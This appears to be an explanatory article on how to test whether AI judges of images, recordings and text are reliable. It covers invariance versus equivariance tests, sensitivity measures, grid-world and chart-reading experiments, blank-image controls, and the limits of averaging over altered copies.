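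The results for shifts fit unstable processing, because answers to factual questions changed in both directions. The results for brightness are harder to interpret. Brightening changed few factual answers. In Huang and colleagues' study, it barely affected ratings for following the instruction but lowered ratings for appearance. This suggests that brightness mostly affects how judges rate a picture rather than what they detect in it. But a learned bias toward bright images would have raised the appearance ratings, so the drop fits better with a fair penalty for how the brightened picture looks.

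The most direct test would compare two versions of an open model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. The tester would show both versions the same pictures at several brightness levels and ask each to count the balloons and rate the picture. If brightness did not change either version's counts, but only the later version rated brighter pictures higher, the preference training would be the likely cause.

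## What can a judge get wrong and still pass?

A judge that gives every picture a 7 passes every invariance test. Its score correctly stays at 7 when the tester crops, brightens or mirrors the balloon picture, but it also stays at 7 when the tester erases both balloons.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues therefore describe a judge by two numbers:

S = share of verdicts that stay the same after a change that preserves the correct verdict

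R = share of verdicts that change after a change that alters the correct verdict

A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict whenever anything changes has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, but averaging S and R would give each of them 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other, so a judge's R can't be inferred from its S.

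They then measured both for seven text judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim stronger, for example by removing a "may", and three people checked that the edited claim went too far. The judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after the harmless edits but changed only 31.9% after the edits that strengthened the claim. Removing a hedge changed 21% of verdicts, and strengthening a quantifier, for example by replacing "some" with "all", changed about 45%.

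The judges returned graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned scores into verdicts. S and R depend on this cut-off, so the researchers compared judges only at settings where S was at least 0.90.

### Success and failure in a grid world

Zhang and colleagues built a similar paired test for vision-language judges, called GridWM-Judge. Each recording shows an agent attempting a task in a simulated grid world, such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and walking to a goal. For every successful recording, they made a matching failure by changing one thing at the start, such as the position of the goal, and replaying the same actions. The simulator confirms that the second attempt fails. The judge sees a selection of frames and decides whether the agent completed the task.

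Their principle, state-conditional invariance, is that the verdict should depend on what happened and not on how the recording presents it. In symbols:

verdict ⊥ presentation | events

For the same events, a judge's verdict should not depend on how those events are presented. A judge that always gives the same verdict meets this condition, so Zhang and colleagues also require a judge to accept the successful recording and reject the matching failure.

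In a test with 18 pairs of recordings, GPT-5.4 judged the frames both as one composite image and as separate images. Its verdicts were the same in both layouts (consistency 1.000), but it accepted only one of the 18 successes (6%) in each. Zhang and colleagues flag any judge that accepts fewer than 10% of successes as degenerate and don't count its stability as evidence of reliability.

The 6% isn't typical of GPT-5.4, which accepted 52% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures in a larger test of 442 pairs. The perfect consistency is also doubtful, because a second figure that includes the failed recordings is only 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to giving the same verdict every time in the larger test, where it accepted 4% of the successes and rejected 99% of the failures.

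Four judges also took a version of the test that began with a successful example of the task. The table gives the results for 432 pairs.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 93% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing at random on each recording would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better. Qwen3-32B behaved like a judge that always answers "success".

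Accuracy can hide this problem if one outcome is much more common than the other. On a collection with 90% failures, these rates would give Claude an accuracy of 85% and Gemini only 67%, even though Gemini is far better at telling a success from its matching failure. A judge that always answered "failure" would score higher than both, at 90%.

A judge's tendency to accept or reject also depends on the prompt and the type of recording. In another test, Claude accepted 26% of successes when asked directly, but 69% when the prompt asked for a structured verdict. With the structured prompt, the share of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 22% to 54%. Gemini accepted 97% of successes in simulated 3D indoor scenes too, but it rejected only 21% of the failures there.

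### What 180 comparisons could have detected

Zhang and colleagues also tested three changes of presentation: reversing the frame order, adding image noise, and altering style (colour, contrast, brightness or sharpness). They made 180 comparisons across ten judges and several conditions. None was significant after the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/180 ≈ 0.0003.

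This is weak evidence that the judges were stable, because each comparison had only 18 pairs of verdicts (1,080 pairs for each type of change, spread over 60 comparisons). For a comparison to reach a p-value below 0.0003, at least 13 verdicts would have to change, all in the same direction.

In the pooled results, altering the style turned a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right in 9% of pairs. Adding noise did so in 12%, and reversing the frames in 21%. With noise, 59 verdicts became wrong and 75 became right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. With reversal, 136 became wrong and 92 became right. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because the same 18 groups of recordings appear throughout.

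### Did the judge miss the change or ignore it?

A judge can fail a sensitivity test because it didn't detect what changed. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) shows that if a judge's verdict depends on the picture only through what the judge reads from it, the verdict can't change more often than the reading does. For example, if erasing a balloon changes the judge's count in only 70% of pictures, at most 70% of its verdicts can change.

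Zhang and colleagues estimated how much misreading the frames contributes to wrong verdicts. For 98 pairs, they gave two judges a written list of observable facts about each recording instead of the frames, leaving out the goal and the outcome. With the list, GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right in 77% of pairs, up from 47%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 93%, up from 60%. This suggests that many of the wrong verdicts came from misreading the frames.

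The same may be true of Qwen3-32B. When the researchers asked it to describe single frames, it scored zero on the agent's position, what was directly in front of the agent, and the other visible objects, which would leave it little basis for telling success from failure.

A judge's verdicts are unreliable whether it misses the evidence or ignores it, but the remedies differ. Clearer images could help a judge that misreads them, while one that reads the scene correctly and still answers "success" needs a different prompt or different training.

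### An error that survives every restyling

A judge that gives different answers for different inputs can still pass an invariance test while being wrong. Suppose a model reads values from bar charts and always adds 5. It reports a value of 20 as 25 whether the bars are blue or red, wide or narrow, so its answers agree perfectly even though they are all wrong.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* how changing the data can expose such an error. If the tester doubles every value in the chart, the correct answer doubles from 20 to 40. The model read 20 as 25, so its answer should double to 50, but it answers 45. The tester can see this mismatch without knowing that the original value was 20. This is an equivariance test, because the correct answer changes by a known rule.

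Let a be the correct answer, e the model's error, so that it answers e(a), and φ the rule by which the edit changes the correct answer. The test can't detect the error exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

An edit doesn't reveal an error if the two operations commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Adding 5 and doubling don't commute, because doubling 20 and then adding 5 gives 45, while adding 5 and then doubling gives 50.

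In an invariance test, the correct answer stays the same, so φ(a) = a and both sides of the equation equal e(a), whatever the error is. The test therefore can't detect an error that is the same in every version of the picture, no matter how many restylings are added. It can still catch errors that depend on the style, such as misreading red bars but not blue ones.

### Two edits that catch every error of one kind

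In many misreadings of numbers, the model reports e(a) = αa + β instead of the correct value a. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two edits are enough to catch every error of this form. One multiplies the data by a number c other than 1, and the other adds a number δ other than 0.

The table shows three faulty readers and a bar with a true value of 20. "Expected" is the answer consistent with the reader's own first answer.

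| Reader's error | First answer | After doubling: expected, actual | After adding 10: expected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 | 25 | 50, 45 | 35, 35 |
| Reads 10% too high | 22 | 44, 44 | 32, 33 |
| Reads 10% too high and adds 5 | 27 | 54, 49 | 37, 38 |

Doubling reveals only the first reader's error, and adding 10 reveals only the second's. In general, the actual and expected answers differ by β(1 − c) after multiplying by c and by δ(α − 1) after adding δ. Both differences are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, meaning the reader makes no error.

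The proof assumes that the tester counts every mismatch, however small. In their experiments, Khanbayov and Kurban allow a difference of 5%, so small errors can pass. If the true value is 200, a reader that always adds 5 will answer 205 at first and 405 after the value is doubled. The expected second answer is 410, twice the first, so the mismatch is only about 1%, well within the 5% allowed.

Mixed-up labels are harder to catch. If a model always confuses the bars for France and Spain, swapping those two labels in the chart doesn't expose the error, because the swap and the error give the same result in either order. Moving every label along by one place works better. A model could permute six labels in 720 ways. Swapping two labels leaves 48 of these undetectable, while moving all six along leaves only 6.

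### What the chart experiments found

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three small open models on charts generated by a program, so they knew the correct answers. They asked the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 900 questions and redrew each chart in eight other styles. The model's answers largely agreed across the styles for 623 questions, but they were wrong for 97 of those questions.

The table shows how many of these 97 stable errors each edit exposed. Not every edit suits every question, so the totals differ.

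| Edit | Errors exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the data | 57 of 64 |
| Add to the data | 48 of 64 |
| Remove the largest value | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change only the axis range | 13 of 97 |

The last edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it tests invariance. Together, the edits flagged 54% of the stable errors while wrongly flagging 14% of correct answers. At the same false alarm rate, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer flagged 26% of the stable errors.

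The edits that change numbers worked much better than the others, as Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted, but this doesn't show that real errors follow the formula αa + β, where a is the correct answer. They sorted 200 wrong answers by hand and classified 151 as having this form. But any single wrong number fits it, since a model that answers 31 instead of 20 might have added 11. The proof requires the model to make the same error on the edited chart, which one answer can't establish.

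A follow-up on 150 charts with six labels compared two ways of relabelling. Swapping two labels flagged 8 charts, and moving all the labels along flagged 66. Khanbayov and Kurban note that this roughly eightfold gain matches the ratio of undetectable errors, which number 48 for the swap and 6 for moving all the labels. The match looks like a coincidence, because the theory gives the number of errors missed and the experiment measured the number caught. If all 720 permutations were equally likely, the swap would catch about 93% of them and moving all the labels would catch about 99%. The rates in the experiment were far lower, which suggests that real mix-ups are mostly of the kinds that these edits miss.

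### From chart readers to judges

These experiments tested chart-reading models rather than judges, but the condition for an undetectable error applies to any system whose correct output changes by a known rule. A pass/fail judge is the simplest case. GridWM-Judge's interventions turn every success into a failure, which reverses the correct verdict.

A pass/fail judge can make only three consistent errors: always answering "success", always answering "failure", or always answering the opposite of the truth. Reversing the outcome exposes the first two, because the verdict should change and doesn't. It doesn't expose the third, because a judge that is always wrong changes its verdict every time, as a perfect judge would. To catch that judge, the tester needs some correct labels, which GridWM-Judge gets from its simulator.

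Swapping the order of two candidates works the same way for a pairwise judge. The correct answer changes from A to B, so the swap exposes a judge that always picks the first candidate but not a judge that always picks the worse candidate.

Scores are harder to test because nobody knows exactly how much they should change when a picture changes. If a judge gives every picture one point too many, an invariance test misses the error, just as it misses a chart reader that always adds 5. To find the error with an equivariance test, the tester would have to change a picture's quality by a known number of points. Erasing one of two balloons should lower the score for matching the prompt, but nobody knows whether it should fall by two points or five. The tester can check only that the score falls, and a judge that adds a point to every score would pass that check.

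If the judge also has to report the number of balloons, the tester can apply the stricter test to that count. Adding a balloon to the picture should raise it by exactly one.

### Answers that don't need the picture

A verdict can also be stable because the judge gets it from the text. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Conviction Without Evidence*, using 60 multiple-choice questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with a medical image to interpret, such as an X-ray or a heart trace. They also replaced each image with a blank white one of the same size.

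For 38 of the 60 questions, the model gave the correct answer in all ten runs with the real image and in all ten with the blank one. It presumably worked out the diagnosis from the written description of the patient. There were only four questions that it answered correctly with the image but not without it. An answer that stays the same when the whole image is removed would almost certainly stay the same after a slight crop, so an invariance test would count those 38 answers as robust even though they don't depend on the image.

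The researchers then tested whether the model was less likely to change its answer when it had been shown the evidence. They challenged the answer either by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming that three specialists agreed on a different one.

| Challenge | Answers changed, real image | Answers changed, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 63% | 52% |
| Three specialists disagree | 94% | 98% |

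The model was no less likely to change its answers when it was given the real image instead of a blank one. The differences in the table are uncertain because each row is based on fewer than 60 questions. The researchers tested a second model only on the 38 questions and with the invented specialists. It changed 34% of its answers with the real image and 37% with the blank one.

In 35 of the 60 cases, the model's response mentioned the blank image, but 29 of those responses still included a confident answer.

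Stability in this study mostly means sticking to an answer under pressure, not giving the same verdict after a change of brightness, and the model was answering questions rather than judging answers. But a judge that grades a written answer may also be able to produce a plausible verdict from the text alone. LLaVA-Critic-72B, the steadiest judge in the study by Lee and colleagues, barely lowered its scores when the picture was black.

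### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

Khan and colleagues gave judges outputs with harmless edits and outputs with planted errors, which deserved a lower score. Their benchmark has over 4,000 edited outputs. A planted error might change a dalmatian to a labrador in a written answer, or add a car to a generated picture when the prompt said "no cars".

The table shows how often the score stayed the same with a plain prompt. A good judge should have low numbers in the columns for errors and high numbers in the columns for harmless edits.

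| Judge | Written answer, error | Written answer, harmless edit | Picture, error | Picture, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 43% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 48% | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 43% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 | 41% | 50% | 55% | 68% |

For pictures, about half of the planted errors left the score unchanged. A judge that misses a forbidden car may well miss a slight crop too, in which case its stable score under cropping would not be evidence that it is reliable.

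Claude's scores for written answers stayed the same about equally often after errors and after harmless edits. Claude may still have told them apart, because this measure doesn't show whether a score rose or fell. Most of the errors that changed its scores might have lowered them, while harmless edits raised and lowered scores at random.

When asked for separate scores on several criteria, GPT-5.4 changed its scores for written answers more often in response to both errors and harmless edits. The share of errors that left its scores unchanged fell from 44% to 28%, and the share of harmless edits that did so fell from 48% to 28%. Khan and colleagues count a reaction if any relevant score changes, so a judge that returns more scores has more chances to react, even to harmless edits.

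### Stable answers are still more often right

Stability is some evidence of accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of questions correctly on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about ordinary photographs. Among the 71% of cases in which no image change altered its answer, accuracy was 88%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% in the rest.

Stability can help predict whether a different model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers from the stability of smaller open models. It identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision.

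The chart experiments by Khanbayov and Kurban show the same pattern. Answers that largely agreed across styles were right 84% of the time, compared with about 36% for the others.

These results are compatible with stable errors because models make different kinds of mistakes. Small changes mostly flip close decisions, which the model often gets wrong anyway, but they don't change answers that are confidently wrong. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures, only 12% of stable answers were wrong, but stable answers were so common that these errors made up about 40% of all mistakes.

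The results compare different answers from the same model, so they don't show that a more stable judge is better. A judge that always gives the same verdict is equally stable on every picture, so its stability doesn't indicate which of its verdicts are right.

### Averaging over altered copies

An obvious way to steady a judge is to show it several slightly altered copies of a picture and average the scores. Write the score for copy i as

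score = correct score + b + uᵢ,

where b is an error that is the same for every copy and uᵢ is an error that varies from copy to copy. As with repeated requests, averaging shrinks the varying errors but not b.

Suppose the balloon picture shows only one balloon, so it deserves a 4, but the judge counts two. It gives four altered copies scores of 7, 8, 7 and 8, for an average of 7.5. Another four copies might average 7.4. The average is very steady but still more than three points too high.

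With pass/fail verdicts, averaging becomes a majority vote, which can lower accuracy on some pictures. The table shows the effect of voting when the judge is right on 70% of the altered copies of one picture and 30% of those of another, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| | One copy | Majority of nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first picture | 70% | 90% |
| Correct on the second picture | 30% | 10% |
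| Two verdicts on the same picture disagree | 42% | 18% |

The vote makes the judge much more consistent on both pictures. It also makes the judge more accurate on the first picture, but on the second it makes a frequent mistake almost certain. Overall accuracy rises if most pictures are like the first. Both effects would be smaller in practice because verdicts on copies of the same picture tend to agree.

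The 97 stable errors in the chart experiments are close to the worst case for majority voting. The model gave largely the same wrong answer in every style, so a vote over the styles would usually return that answer. Chen and colleagues make the related point that combining several verdicts may make a judge more consistent, but their framework gives no reason to expect it to make the judge more sensitive to changes that matter.

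For some changes, averaging guarantees a perfect result in the invariance test. Let M(x) be the mirror image of picture x, and define a new score as

J′(x) = [J(x) + J(M(x))] / 2.

Suppose J′ scores a picture x by averaging judge J's scores for x and its mirror image M(x). Mirroring a picture twice restores the original, so J′(M(x)) averages the same two scores and equals J′(x). Apart from noise, this holds for any judge J, however bad, even when the two versions deserve different scores. If the prompt asks for a right-handed guitarist, J′ can't give the mirrored, left-handed version a lower score.
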